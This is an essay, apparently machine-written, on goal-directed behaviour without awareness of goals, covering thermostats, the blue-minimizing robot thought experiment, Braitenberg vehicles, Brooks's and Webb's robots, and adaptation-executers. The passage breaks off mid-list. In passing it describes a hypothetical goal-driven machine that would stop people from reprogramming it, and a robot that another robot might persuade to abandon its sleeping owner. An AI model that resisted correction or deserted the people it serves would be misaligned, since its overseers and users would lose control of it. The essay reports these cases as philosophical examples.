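# Goal-directed behaviour without awareness of goals: scripted robots, insects, bacteria and plants

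## What it means to serve an end without knowing it

Goal-directed behaviour without awareness of goals is behaviour that reliably brings about a result the agent knows nothing about. Bacteria swim toward food, shoots grow toward light, digger wasps stock nests for young they will never meet, and machines do jobs that only their builders understand. Since the middle of the twentieth century, biologists and philosophers have disagreed about whether such agents have goals or whether people merely describe them as if they did. Writers on artificial intelligence face a similar problem when they try to say what goal, if any, a trained program has.

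A worker honeybee eats the eggs that other workers lay, so the colony rears the queen's offspring instead. In the thought experiment of *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, a robot fires a laser at whatever its camera registers as blue, so the blue objects around it disappear. Either result would make sense as somebody's aim, but it is unclear whose.

In the robot's case, a person wanted the blue objects gone. The robot is a scripted agent, meaning that its responses follow rules linking conditions to actions, and no state in it represents the result those rules serve. In the bee's case, there is no such person. Natural selection favoured bees that ate the eggs, but selection is a process and has no desires. According to Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, the bee doesn't want anything either, because its nervous system is too simple, its behaviour is too rigid, and hormones are enough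 to explain what it does. The only remaining candidate is the biologist who describes the bee, and it would be odd if the goal were the biologist's.

### Four claims

"It has a goal" can mean at least four things. Here, an end is the result that a behaviour serves, whether or not the agent represents it.

1. Service: the behaviour serves an end.
2. Convergence: the behaviour arrives at that end from many starting points and despite disturbance.
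3. Representation: a state inside the agent stands for the end and helps to steer behaviour toward it.
4. Awareness: the agent consciously experiences, or knows, what it is aiming at.

Each claim on this list is weaker than the one below it, in the sense that establishing it leaves the next one open. People still move easily from the first claim to the last, often within a sentence.

A trait needs only a function to serve an end, meaning an effect for which a designer built it or natural selection kept it. A stag's antlers have a function, but Okasha remarks that it makes no sense to ask what their goal is, since antlers do not do anything. Some behaviour also has a function but hardly a goal. The knee reflex presumably helps people to stay on their feet, but a leg that meets an obstacle on the way up does not take another route. The philosopher Ernest Nagel used this reflex as an example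 of a programmed process that nobody would call goal-directed.

The requirement of convergence excludes the knee. Nagel named two signs of convergence, persistence and plasticity. McShea, in *Teleology*, describes persistence as the ability to recover from errors and plasticity as the ability to home in from multiple starting points. A homing torpedo has both, and McShea's explanation is mostly about the torpedo's surroundings. The target ship fills the water around it with sound, which turns the torpedo back wherever it strays. McShea thinks that all goal-directed systems work this way, by moving within a larger field that directs them. Even if that is too sweeping, the torpedo shows that a system can keep finding its target because of how its surroundings are laid out, without containing a picture of the target.

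Researchers still disagree about whether animals ever make long journeys without representing their destination. Albatrosses find their way over open ocean, and the biologist Gabrielle Nevitt has speculated that they build up a map of its features. *Animal navigation without mental representation* argues instead that places are nested within larger places, so a travelling animal meets vistas in an orderly sequence and can reach its destination without having represented it in advance. Whoever is right about albatrosses, the dispute makes sense only if converging on a destination is different from representing it.

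An organism can represent something without being aware of it. Cognitive scientists routinely attribute unconscious representations to organisms, and even to their subsystems, and Okasha allows that some of these could represent goals. *GOALIATH*, a psychological theory of goal-directed behaviour, adopts an older distinction between goals as they shape what a person pursues "regardless of awareness or volition", goals as the person experiences them, and goals as an observer attributes them to the behaviour. If human goals can operate without awareness, there is no reason to require awareness before attributing a goal representation to an insect, or to infer awareness from that representation.

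The ordering is flawed because a claim lower on the list does not always imply the ones above it. An agent can represent an end and fail to converge on it. People take up goals and drop them an hour later, and a salmon may head for the stream where it hatched after the stream has dried up. So the list ranks claims by how much they imply about the inside of the agent, not agents by how well they perform. An agent low on the list may be very bad at getting what it wants.

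### What a thermostat stores

The standard example of convergence is the thermostat, which works by negative feedback, meaning that a deviation from a set value triggers a change that reduces the deviation. Suppose somebody sets it to 20 °C. A sensor produces a temperature reading, *T*, and a switch responds to the difference *e* = 20 − *T*. The switch turns the heater on when *e* rises above 0.5, turns it off when *e* falls below −0.5, and otherwise leaves it as it was.

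Suppose somebody opens a window in January. The reading drops to 19.4, *e* reaches 0.6, and the heater comes on and runs until the reading passes 20.5. The feedback is "negative" because the heater counteracts the deviation. With the wiring reversed, the heater would come on in a hot room and make it hotter. The device has no rule about windows and needs none, because a draught and a snowstorm both register as a lower *T*. This is why such a simple mechanism copes with circumstances that its designer never listed.

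The thermostat stores only a set temperature, which it compares with the reading at its sensor. People buy it for comfort, but nothing in the device represents comfort. It will heat an empty house to 20 degrees just as it would an occupied one, and it will keep doing so when an occupant has a fever and wants a cool room.

Whether the thermostat contains a representation of a goal depends on which goal is meant. The position of its dial plausibly represents a temperature, but not anyone's comfort. On most days the set temperature also keeps the owner comfortable, so it is easy to assume that the thermostat represents comfort because it represents temperature. The same ambiguity arises with living things, although nobody set a target for them.

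### McFarland's three kinds of system

David McFarland, who studied animal behaviour at Oxford, classified these systems differently. *Goal attaining systems* (2011), a short blog post, summarises the classification from his book *Guilty Robots, Happy Dogs*. A goal-achieving system registers, perhaps only implicitly, that it has reached a goal state; the examples are a doorbell buzzer and a flower that opens in the sun. A goal-seeking system moves toward a goal state without recognising that it is doing so, as when a marble spinning in a bowl comes to rest at the bottom. A goal-directed system, such as a thermostat or a human making plans, represents the goal state and uses feedback to bring it about.

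This division cuts across the four claims. The marble reaches the bottom of the bowl from any point on the rim, and returns there after a nudge, so outwardly it converges as well as anything does. But the bottom is not an end in the sense used here, because nobody designed the marble to get there and selection did not shape it. (Whether a definition based on behaviour alone can exclude the marble is a long-standing problem.) The goal-directed class is wide enough to include both a dial and a person planning a holiday. That grouping is reasonable if the question is whether some inner state sets the target, but it does not help determine whether anyone is aware of the target.

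McFarland himself was far more sceptical about goals than the tidy division suggests. In his chapter of *Goals, No-Goals and Own Goals* (Montefiore and Noble, 1989), he questioned whether the scientific study of animal behaviour needs the concept of goal-directedness at all. According to Okasha, he held that not even human behaviour is genuinely goal-directed, and that natural selection has programmed people to believe otherwise. He apparently took this view because he did not believe in mental representation. His opponents had no clear criterion to offer in reply. Montefiore and Noble, who edited the book, recall that the Oxford seminars behind it looked for a way to classify any piece of behaviour, given the most detailed observation, as definitely goal-directed or not, but did not find one. They came to think it more useful to ask why people use such concepts and whether explanations can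 do without them.

### Three professions, three meanings

Okasha distinguishes three settings in which scientists attribute goals, and "goal" means something different in each. Some of the disagreement disappears once it is clear which meaning a scientist is using.

In the mid-century debate about purpose in biology, "goal" meant an endpoint that a process reliably reaches. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr could say that the goal of a bacterium's movement is to reach water with more oxygen, and that the goal of meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, is to produce cells with half the usual number of chromosomes. Neither use of the word implies a mind. In this broad sense, behaviour is goal-directed if it converges on an end from many starting points and despite disturbance.

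Researchers who study animal learning use a much stricter definition, which counts behaviour as goal-directed only when a representation of its outcome, and of that outcome's value, causes it. *GOALIATH* cites a well-known pair of criteria from Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson, under which the animal must show some knowledge of how its action relates to the outcome and some sign of wanting that outcome. Experimenters therefore make a reward worthless and watch whether the animal still works for it, which *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) treats as a way to tell goals from habits. An insect flying toward a lamp is goal-directed by Mayr's standard, but the animal-learning literature uses it as the stock example of behaviour that is not goal-directed, in contrast to a rat working its way out of a maze.

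Evolutionary theorists use the word in another way. They treat the function of a behaviour as if it were the organism's goal, and say that swallows migrate because they want to escape the cold, or that a female rat kills malformed pups because she does not want to waste resources on them. Such sentences explain why the behaviour evolved but don't describe what happens in the animal while it acts. So a theorist who says that worker bees want the queen's brood reared and a physiologist who says that bees want nothing can both be right.

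Okasha defends the evolutionary usage, but holds that it makes sense to treat an organism as an agent with a goal only when its traits have evolved to promote the same overall result. They usually have, but an ant that carries a certain liver fluke is an exception. Every evening it climbs a blade of grass and clamps itself to the tip, where a grazing sheep may swallow it. The fluke needs to get into a sheep to complete its life cycle, so the climb serves the parasite's end and can't be explained by any benefit to the ant.

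### Pulling the rule and the end apart

Under normal conditions, an agent that follows a good rule behaves the same way as an agent that pursues the end, so watching them for longer will not tell them apart. A perturbation test can help by changing the circumstances so that following the rule and reaching the end require different actions.

In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright used the example of freshwater plankton, which change their depth during the day. Experiments with artificial light show that this movement keeps the light around them roughly constant. Wright took the function of the behaviour to be a steady supply of oxygen. Okasha corrects the biology and suggests that the benefit is more likely something like avoiding predators, but the example has the same structure either way. In a lake, brightness and danger rise and fall together, so a single movement deals with both. A lamp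 can change the brightness without changing the danger. If the plankton then respond to the lamp, light is steering them, whatever advantage preserved the behaviour over generations.

A disturbance can show whether an agent follows a rule or the end it serves only when the two require different actions. When someone opens a window, the thermostat's rule and the owner's comfort both require heat, so a warm room afterwards shows only that the feedback works. But if someone puts a reading lamp beside the sensor, the sensor may register 23 degrees while the rest of the room sinks to 15. The rule then keeps the heater off, although the owner's comfort requires it on. Jonathan Hill and colleagues (2025), in a passage that Stephen Downes quotes, give a reason to expect such gaps in living things as well. They say that markers for goals, rather than the goals themselves, start and stop an organism's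 actions. Wherever an agent relies on a marker, an experimenter can in principle change the marker without changing the goal.

Behaviour that looks planned may follow a simple rule. *Portia* spiders make long detours around obstacles to reach their prey, losing sight of it on the way, and they seem to scan the terrain before they set out. Okasha, drawing on the psychologist Louise Barrett, reports that experiments point to a rule of thumb, in which the presence or absence of horizontal lines in the spider's view determines which way it moves at each moment. On that account, explaining the detour by what the spider believes and wants would lead a researcher away from the mechanism.

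Even so, neither outcome of a perturbation test is enough on its own to show whether an agent represents its end. An agent that still reaches the end may be relying on another cue that the experimenter did not disturb, and one that misses it may have represented the end but received bad information. A driver with a broken fuel gauge runs out of petrol, as does a machine that stops for fuel only when the needle touches empty, but the driver still wanted to arrive. The difference shows up later, when the driver stops trusting the gauge and starts counting miles. A fair test therefore has to leave the agent some other evidence that things have gone wrong, and enough time to act on it.

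## A robot that follows a script

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, made up the blue-shooting robot in 2011 to open a series of posts on whether people have goals. *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* gives the robot's entire program in a few sentences, which amount to a loop of five steps:

1. Move forward a fixed distance.
2. Sweep the camera across the scene.
3. Average the red, green and blue values of the pixels in the image.
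4. If the average for blue passes a threshold, stop and fire the laser at the blue area.
5. Go back to step 1.

Anyone watching the robot would probably conclude that it exists to get rid of blue things. They might guess that it is a surgical robot that burns away cancer cells marked with blue dye, or a weapon for use against terrorists in blue uniforms. Either guess would predict its behaviour well as long as everything that looks blue is blue and the laser destroys whatever it hits.

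Cameras usually record each colour as a number from 0 to 255. If the threshold is 150, a blue coat that fills the picture, with red, green and blue values of about 20, 40 and 200, sets off the laser, but a grey box at 110, 110 and 110 does not. Taken literally, the rule also fails in two cases that Alexander doesn't discuss. A white wall at 240, 240 and 240 would set off the laser, because white surfaces reflect a lot of blue light as well as red and green. A blue bead on a brown carpet would not set it off, because the bead would barely change the average.

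### The hologram and the lens

Alexander's own tests are more elaborate. In one, the robot enters a room where a grey projector casts a hologram of a blue object. The projector doesn't pass the threshold for firing but the hologram does, so the robot fires at the hologram and the laser goes through it. The robot does the same on every later visit, although one shot at the projector would remove the blue for good.

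In another test, somebody fits the camera with a lens that inverts colours, so blue appears yellow and yellow appears blue. The robot now fires at yellow objects and drives past blue ones. A commenter on the post suggested another test with a blue-tinted mirror, which would make the robot shoot itself.

| Situation | What the code does | What a real minimiser of blue would do |
|---|---|---|
| A blue object stands in range | Fires and destroys it | Destroys it |
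| A grey projector casts a blue hologram | Fires through the hologram on every visit | Destroys the projector |
| Somebody approaches with an inverting lens | Nothing, unless that person is wearing blue | Prevents the change |
| The lens is on | Fires at yellow objects and passes blue ones | Removes the lens, or fires at whatever looks yellow |
| A blue-tinted mirror stands ahead | Fires, and hits itself | Avoids wrecking itself while other blue objects remain |

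Alexander bases his argument on the code because failed tests alone would not rule out a goal. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, and a utility maximiser picks the action whose outcome has the highest number. The robot's loop contains no outcomes to compare, and it doesn't check whether a shot worked.

Alexander also rejects making the goal more complicated to fit the robot's behaviour, for instance by adding an exception for holograms. He compares this to overfitting, in which a curve passes through every existing data point but predicts new ones badly. He concludes that the robot is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer".

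### A mind with no access to the controls

Alexander then gives the robot a side module with human-level intelligence. The module can't read the robot's source code and learns about the robot only by watching it, so it reaches the same conclusion as an outside observer and may decide that it is on a quest to rid the world of blue. Even after somebody teaches the module how hologram projectors work, the robot goes on shooting at the hologram, because its loop takes no input from the module. When the lens goes on, the module can tell that the robot is shooting yellow objects, and it may feel horror and shame at having strayed from its quest.

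The module has a belief about what the robot is trying to do, and perhaps conscious experience as well. Yet no state in the robot both represents the removal of blue and steers the laser. A sincere report of a goal is therefore poor evidence of what controls behaviour, unless the part that makes the report influences the behaviour. The example can't show whether human awareness also lacks influence, because Alexander simply stipulated that the module has none. One commenter complained that he had reduced consciousness to "an impotent spectator".

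Another commenter questioned whether the module should identify with the laser. If the robot's program took over a person's motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement, the commenter argued, the person would conclude that they had lost control of their body, not that they now cared only about blue. Alexander doubted this, because he thought that some ways of taking over the motor cortex would leave people inventing reasons for whatever their bodies did. He offered examples from neurology, but without references. The disagreement would be easier to resolve if the module had a loudspeaker, because observers would soon hear that two systems shared one chassis and would stop calling the whole robot a blue-minimiser.

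### What the replies change

Some readers kept the word "goal" but defined it more narrowly. One said that the robot's goal is to shoot at whatever it sees as blue, and that it achieves this goal. The same reader accepted that if a bug made the robot miss a blue object every ten days, the bug would have to count as part of the goal. Defined this way, "goal" is another name for the program, and it doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't already predict from the program.

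Others tried to describe the goal as a preference and kept finding exceptions. One suggestion was that the robot prefers seeing blue and shooting to seeing blue and not shooting, but in front of a blue mirror it would destroy its own gun and then be unable to shoot. Another was that it prefers trying to shoot, but it would also fire a shot that damaged its program and ended all further attempts. The exchange ended with one of them conceding that goals could not describe the robot's behaviour.

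A commenter who had written about control theory thought that the robot does have a goal but isn't aware of it. On this view the robot works like a thermostat. It controls the number of blue objects, its set point is zero, and firing brings the number closer to zero. The robot would fail against blue objects that lasers can't harm, but a thermostat also fails when a source of heat is strong enough. The comparison fits the surroundings that the designers had in mind, where shooting does reduce the amount of blue.

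Alexander answered that no variable in the program corresponds to the number of blue objects. He also argued that a feedback loop isn't enough for a goal. A machine that really aimed to kill terrorists, he said, would stop a hacker from reprogramming it to make cars, because that would leave more terrorists alive. The blue robot would let anybody reprogram it. A thermostat would too, so Alexander's standard excludes the textbook example of goal-directed machinery. He allowed that the robot has goals in a loose sense of the word, and repeated his thesis that those goals are tied to one context and the robot can't reflect on them.

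Wei Dai, a computer scientist who also commented on *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, described a robot that behaves the same way but works differently internally. It models the world as a two-dimensional grid of coloured cells and always predicts that firing at a blue cell will change the cell's colour. Its utility function subtracts one for each blue cell. If *n* cells are blue, doing nothing has a predicted utility of −*n* and a shot has a predicted utility of −(*n* − 1), so the robot fires. In the hologram room the cell stays blue after the shot, but the robot makes the same prediction on the next round and fires again.

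From outside, this robot looks the same as Alexander's, but it represents an outcome and attaches a value to it, and Alexander's robot does neither. Pointless shots at a hologram therefore don't show that a machine lacks a goal. Suppose an engineer corrected the grid model so that it predicted no effect from shooting the hologram and a clear cell from shooting the projector. The same utility function would then make the robot fire at the projector, whereas the loop that controls Alexander's robot contains no model to correct.

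Wei Dai asked what the grid robot "actually wants", given that the world is not a grid of coloured cells. One reply was that it wants fewer blue cells according to its current model, and that this probably matches no coherent set of preferences about the real world. Another was that if the utility function covers only the grid, tampering with the camera would satisfy it as well as firing the laser. So the grid robot has a goal, but that goal may not be about blue objects.

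In 2021 Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, imagined that programmers had trained the robot with rewards for blasting blue objects instead of writing its loop by hand. The robot would then look like a badly designed utility maximiser. Armstrong also imagined an improved version working inside a patient. This robot finds that the blue cells share other features, because they are cancer cells that a surgeon has dyed. It also finds that the match is imperfect, since some healthy cells are blue, some cancer cells aren't, and there is loose dye. It infers that its reward may be a rough stand-in for destroying cancer cells, becomes cautious, and asks its programmers what they meant.

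Armstrong said clearly that none of this would happen unless somebody designed it in, and a commenter saw no principled way to decide when the robot should stop and ask. Armstrong's proposal doesn't dispute Alexander's verdict on the original robot. It adds a machine that treats its instructions as evidence about a goal, so it can change what it does when blue dye and cancer don't match.

### Urges and preferences in people

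Alexander was mainly interested in people. In *To what degree do we have goals?*, a follow-up from July 2011, he argued that observers attribute goals because it saves work. He could never have predicted his computer opponent in the strategy game *Civilization IV* by working through its code, but he could by assuming that it wanted to win. It would attack if he left a border city undefended, and build pikemen if he raised a lot of cavalry. The shortcut fails when following the program's rules doesn't help it win, just as following its rule in the hologram room doesn't help the robot remove blue.

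Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, commented that the robot doesn't seem to steer the world toward any particular outcome once the context changes. Alexander turned this into a test for human motives. A dieter feels an urge to eat a cookie in front of him, but no urge to press a red button that would teleport a cookie from the shop into his stomach. He would gladly press a green button that removed his urge to eat the cookie. A boy who wants to be an astronaut would press a button that made him one and avoid a button that took the wish away. Alexander counts the boy's wish as a preference and the dieter's urge as something closer to the robot's loop.

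By this test, people have some goals and many scripts. But Alexander imagined the answers, and a hungrier dieter might well press the red button. One reader also objected that if people's goals are just a convenient fiction, their beliefs could equally be called one, and so could the attempt to find out the truth about robots. The reader advised discarding any definition of a goal that humans don't meet.

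### Four ways to wire a vehicle

The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described a family of simple machines as thought experiments in his book *Vehicles* (1984). But Shalizi points out in *Hume on Wheels, or, One Must Imagine Frankenstein Happy* that anybody could build them, and that engineers had made very similar devices in the 1940s and 1950s.

In the simplest vehicle, a wire runs from one sensor to one motor, so the vehicle speeds up where the stimulus is strong and slows down where it is weak. The next vehicle has a light sensor and a driven wheel on each side. Each sensor's wire can run to the wheel on its own side or cross to the other, and it can speed the wheel up from rest or slow it down from a normal speed of, say, 10. If a lamp stands ahead and to the left, the left sensor might read 6 and the right one 4. The vehicle turns toward its slower wheel, so the wiring determines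 which way it turns.

| Wiring | Left wheel | Right wheel | What happens | What Braitenberg calls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same side, speeds the wheel up | 6 | 4 | Turns right, away from the lamp | A coward |
| Crossed, speeds the wheel up | 4 | 6 | Turns left and hits the lamp at speed | Aggressive |
| Same side, slows the wheel down | 4 | 6 | Turns left and stops facing the lamp | In love |
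| Crossed, slows the wheel down | 6 | 4 | Lingers near the lamp, then turns away | An explorer |

At this moment the "aggressive" and "loving" vehicles have the same wheel speeds. They differ only as they get closer to the lamp, when the stronger light makes the aggressive one speed up and the loving one stop.

The vehicle "in love" finds the lamp from many starting positions and turns back toward it after a push, so it converges about as well as a homing torpedo. But its wires carry only the present readings, so if somebody removes the lamp, the vehicle has no record of it to steer by. The psychological names don't always fit the behaviour either. When the lamp is straight ahead of the "coward", both sensors read the same, so both wheels turn at the same speed and the vehicle accelerates into the lamp instead of turning away.

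Braitenberg's general lesson was that designing a mechanism to do something is easier than working out how nature does it. Robohub's *Simple robots, complex behaviors* (2015) quotes his warning that people who analyse a mechanism tend to overestimate its complexity. This is a good reason to try a simple explanation of an animal first, but it isn't evidence that the simple explanation is right. Braitenberg also thought that some things need more than four wires. Shalizi recounts that the later vehicles learn associations and, near the end of the book, acquire circuits that predict what will happen next.

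### Robots without a central model

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, applied the idea to robots in real offices. Earlier mobile robots, such as Shakey in the late 1960s, sensed the world, built a model of it, used the model to plan and then acted. They were very slow and spent most of their computing time on perception and modelling. Brooks's 1991 paper *Intelligence Without Reason* describes robots that run many simple behaviours in parallel. No single part of such a robot holds a complete model of the world or controls the whole robot.

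A robot called Herbert collected soda cans. It wandered until it found a can, picked it up and brought it back to where it had started. It stored nothing for longer than three seconds, and its behaviours coordinated through their effects on the world rather than by sending one another messages. A laser scanner found something shaped like a can and drove the wheels until the arm was in line with it. The arm's circuits monitored the wheels and started moving the arm when the wheels stopped. Sensors on the arm guided the hand to the can, and when the can broke an infrared beam between the fingers, the hand closed. To get home, Herbert followed rules about doorways, such as turning left after going south through a door. The gap between its fingers determined whether it used the outward rules or the homeward ones.

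Brooks reports over a hundred successful pickups and many hours of reliable navigation, but only one demonstration of the whole errand. The chips worked loose in their sockets about every fifteen minutes. Herbert appeared to plan paths and build maps, but it did neither. The design also made good use of luck. If a person handed Herbert a can, the arm would retract just as if Herbert had found the can itself. Herbert would presumably have carried home anything else that held its fingers apart. If someone had moved it to another room halfway through, its rules for getting home would have started from the wrong door.

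Brooks rejected explicit representations of goals inside the machine, but objected when critics took him to reject representation altogether. His robots varied. The earliest, Allen, used sonar to keep away from people and had a further layer that chose a place to head for. Toto, which Maja Matarić programmed, built a map from landmarks. Each landmark had its own small circuit, linked to those of neighbouring landmarks. To send Toto somewhere, a higher layer excited the circuit for the destination. The excitation spread along the links to the circuit for Toto's present position, where it supplied a direction of travel.

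No central system reads Toto's map, but the excited circuit stands for a target and helps steer the robot toward it, which is all a goal representation requires. So Toto is not a scripted agent, unlike Herbert, which came from the same laboratory and also has no central model.

Brooks believed that his approach could eventually extend to all of human intelligence. Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, agreed that a startling amount of intelligent activity needs no reasoning, but argued that there are limits to what a creature without concepts can do. The two robots give a small example of one such limit. Herbert could find its way home, but nobody could send it anywhere else without rewriting its rules.

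### A robot that approaches a cricket's song

Barbara Webb built robots to test ideas about one animal doing one thing, a female cricket making her way to a singing male. The female has to pick out the song of her own species, find its direction, and settle on one male when several are singing. It is natural to suppose that one part of her brain recognises the song and another part then steers. Webb and Harrison, in *Phonotaxis in Crickets and Robots*, describe a machine that does without this division. (Phonotaxis is movement guided by sound.)

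A cricket's ears are on its legs, and tubes connect them, so sound reaches each eardrum from outside and also, after a delay, from the other side of the body. The robot has two microphones 18 millimetres apart. Its circuit takes the signal from each and subtracts a delayed copy of the signal from the other. The delay, τ, is about 53 microseconds, a quarter of a cycle at the song's pitch of 4.7 kilohertz. Sound takes about the same time to travel between the microphones. If the song comes from directly to the left, the left microphone receives *s*(*t*), the right one receives *s*(*t* − τ), and the subtraction gives:

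- left: *s*(*t*) − *s*(*t* − 2τ)
- right: *s*(*t* − τ) − *s*(*t* − τ) = 0

Since 2τ is half a cycle, *s*(*t* − 2τ) is the exact opposite of *s*(*t*), so the left signal doubles and the right one vanishes. At twice the pitch, 2τ would be a whole cycle and both signals would vanish, so the robot could not detect the direction. Real circuits don't match this arithmetic exactly, but the robot did locate sounds of the wrong pitch less accurately, although it had no separate filter for pitch.

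Four simulated neurons then steer the robot. On each side, an auditory neuron excites a motor neuron and weakens the corresponding connection on the other side. A louder sound makes an auditory neuron fire sooner, so the one nearer the song fires first and the robot turns that way. A rapid run of spikes also weakens a connection until a pause lets it recover. As a result, only the start of each burst of sound strongly excites the motor neuron, which usually needs several such bursts close together before it fires. If the song is very fast, the connection has no time to recover, and if it is very slow, the effect of each burst fades before the next arrives. The robot therefore turns only toward songs within a certain range of tempos, without a separate component for recognising them.

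Webb and Harrison let the robot turn but not advance, and played it bursts of sound at nine tempos, with 18 to 82 milliseconds between the start of one burst and the next. The robot tracked the sound only at intervals from 26 to 58 milliseconds and did best between 34 and 50, which closely resembles the preference of real crickets.

The robot also reproduced behaviour that biologists had taken as a sign of more elaborate processing. When a song came from directly overhead, the robot meandered as crickets do, because small differences between its two sides tipped it one way and then the other. When the experimenters added a continuous sound on one side, it turned to face directly away from that sound, where the rhythm of the song was clearer. Nobody had designed the circuit to choose between songs, but the robot settled on one of two identical songs and preferred the louder if they differed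 in volume. When one song had intervals of 40 milliseconds and the other 60, it chose the faster, as crickets do.

Crickets also turn when the scene around them rotates, which helps them hold a straight course. Webb and Harrison gave a larger robot both this reflex and the one that turns it toward the song, and at first added the two outputs. Every turn toward the song then made the scene rotate, so the visual reflex turned the robot back. They solved this by making each turn toward the song switch off the visual reflex until the turn was over.

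Using sound alone, this larger robot failed to reach the speaker in 2 of 22 trials, apparently because of echoes. With vision added, it never failed, but its average path was not significantly shorter. When the experimenters made the left motor run 20 per cent faster than the right, the robot reached the speaker in only half of ten trials using sound alone. Webb (2001) reports in *View From the Boundary* that with vision added, it went directly to the speaker in all but one. *Robot Phonotaxis in the Wild*, by Horchler, Reeve and colleagues, describes moving the cricket system to an autonomous outdoor robot whose way of walking was modelled on that of cockroaches.

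### What the robot shows about the cricket

The female cricket's walk normally ends at a mate, but nothing in the robot represents a mate, and both cricket and robot will track a loudspeaker. Webb argues that the behaviour doesn't need an internal representation of the song or its position either. The auditory neurons do respond to the song, and Webb calls this "causal" representation, in the weak sense in which the current in a wire represents the position of a switch. Representation in this sense means only that the nervous system has a role in controlling behaviour, which is not in dispute. If that were enough, almost every neuron between the ear and the leg would count as a goal representation.

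The cricket may not work the same way as the robot. Webb (2001), in *Can robots make good models of biological behaviour?*, points out that two systems can behave alike through different mechanisms, so a model that matches an animal's behaviour does not necessarily explain it. Lord Kelvin was therefore too generous to model-builders when he said that he understood a subject if he could make a mechanical model of it, a remark Webb and Reeve quote at the start of *Robot Models of Cricket Auditory Behaviour*.

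The robot undermines arguments that a behaviour must require particular machinery. Biologists had seen crickets choose between songs and turn away from a continuous sound, and some had inferred that the brain filters the song on each side and then compares the results. The robot does both things with no explicit filter or comparison. Webb and Harrison claim only that the evidence so far does not require a more complex explanation than the robot's mechanism. Their case rests on more than matching behaviour, because the robot's auditory neurons copy the responses of a known pair in the cricket. However, a cricket has around 100,000 times as many neurons as the robot's circuit. Some of those must control six jointed legs and all the cricket's other behaviour, so the difference in number is weak evidence either way.

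Recording from a cricket's brain may not easily show whether it has a song recogniser. In 1984 the biologist Schildberger reported cricket neurons whose firing rate closely follows how likely the animal is to track a song at each tempo, which makes them look very much like the missing recogniser. But Webb found the same pattern in the robot's output neurons, whose firing rate plays no part in its behaviour. The robot turns in response to the timing of the spikes, well before anyone could reasonably estimate their rate. A biologist recording from the robot could therefore have mistaken these neurons for a song recogniser. To find out what the cricket's neurons do, researchers need to trace the connections that make them fire as they do, and Webb noted in 2001 that nobody had fully done so.

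## How design and natural selection put an end into a script

Webb and Harrison chose the cricket robot's circuit to see whether it would bring the robot to the song. A female cricket's way of turning also serves an end, mating with a male of her own species, but nobody chose her circuit. Natural selection can produce such a rule for turning even though nothing inside or outside the animal represents that end.

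### How a rule spreads

Suppose most females in a population turn toward any loud chirping, but one in a thousand inherits a circuit that responds only to the tempo of her own species' song.

1. Females with the new circuit spend fewer nights walking toward the wrong males, and on average they leave 1 per cent more offspring.
2. Their offspring tend to inherit the circuit, so the ratio of new circuits to old ones grows by about 1 per cent in each generation.
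3. After *t* generations the ratio is (1/999) × 1.01^*t*, ignoring the complications of sexual inheritance. It passes 999 to 1 after roughly 1,390 generations, and by then nearly every female has the new circuit.

The circuit gave its bearers the 1 per cent gain in the place where they lived, but that gain isn't stored in the circuit, and no cricket has access to it. If another species with the same tempo moved into the meadow, the gain could become a loss, but every living female would still turn toward that tempo. Selection might remove the circuit over many generations, but it couldn't correct the mistake in any one cricket.

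LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* quotes the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who wrote that natural selection "cannot directly 'see' an individual organism in a specific situation". They concluded that organisms are better thought of as executing adaptations than as maximising fitness (roughly, success in leaving descendants).

Yudkowsky applied their remark to human taste buds in 2007. Sugar and fat were scarce for our ancestors, and people who liked them got more calories and had more children. Today the same preference leads people to eat ice cream. According to the LessWrong Wiki, if taste buds worked to maximise fitness, people with too many calories and too few micronutrients would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful.

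An adaptation-executer need not be a scripted agent. Alexander's *Willpower, Human and Machine* (Astral Codex Ten) describes evolution as first inserting mechanical behaviours, such as growing toward light, and later adding drives, such as hunger, which animals work out how to satisfy. People don't inherit a rule for getting Swiss cheese from the fridge. Someone who goes to the kitchen for cheese has a goal representation, but the goal it represents is cheese rather than descendants.

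One reader of Yudkowsky's essay thought that it confused how organisms behave with why. By the essay's reasoning, the reader said, the chess computer Deep Blue merely executes instructions and doesn't try to get good positions. But Deep Blue's program calculates how good its position is and chooses moves accordingly, whereas a couple using contraception don't calculate how many descendants they can expect. The reader was right that the two explanations can both be true. People have a taste for sugar because it helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, and somebody may eat a third biscuit because of that taste. In an unfamiliar environment, though, the taste predicts what a person will do better than fitness does.

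### What a programmer can do and selection can't

A programmer can also leave the goal out of the script, as in the code of the blue-shooting robot. Yudkowsky made the same point with a screwdriver. Its designer imagined a screw turning, and that thought helped bring the tool into existence. But the tool itself contains no such thought, only a shape that won't change to fit a different screw.

So an evolved rule and a written one can both lack any reference to the end they serve, but they come about differently. The programmer has the end in mind beforehand, can see that the robot has failed when it fires through a hologram, and can rewrite the loop the same day. Natural selection involves no such comparison between the rule and its end. A programmer can also tell us what the laser was for, but a biologist has to infer an evolved rule's function from its effects, many of which occurred in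 surroundings that no longer exist.

In 1868 Robert MacKenzie, a critic of Darwin, complained that Darwin's theory required a maker who did not know how to make the thing. In *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"* (2009), the philosopher of mind Daniel Dennett accepts that description and thinks Darwin was right that the maker needs no understanding. He compares this with Alan Turing's discovery that a machine can do arithmetic without knowing what arithmetic is.

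### A robot for a sleeping owner

It is unclear whether a maker that understands nothing can make things that have purposes. Dennett approached this question with a thought experiment. Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to sleep in a refrigerated capsule until 2401. You could install the capsule somewhere with plenty of water and sunlight, but it couldn't move if somebody decided to build a road there. So you put it inside a giant robot that can find energy and escape from danger.

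You will be unconscious, so the robot has to make its own plans. It may meet other sleepers' robots and compete with them for fuel or form alliances. Some of its projects may last a century. Another robot might persuade it to abandon you.

Several philosophers, among them John Searle and Jerry Fodor, held that machines have only borrowed purposes. On their view, the robot's search for fuel has a point only because you wanted to be kept alive, whereas your own purposes are original and come from nobody else. (They were mainly debating intentionality, the property of being about something, but the argument applies to purposes too.) Dennett's reply has three premises and a conclusion:

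1. However sophisticated a machine is, it borrows its purposes from the people who make or use it.
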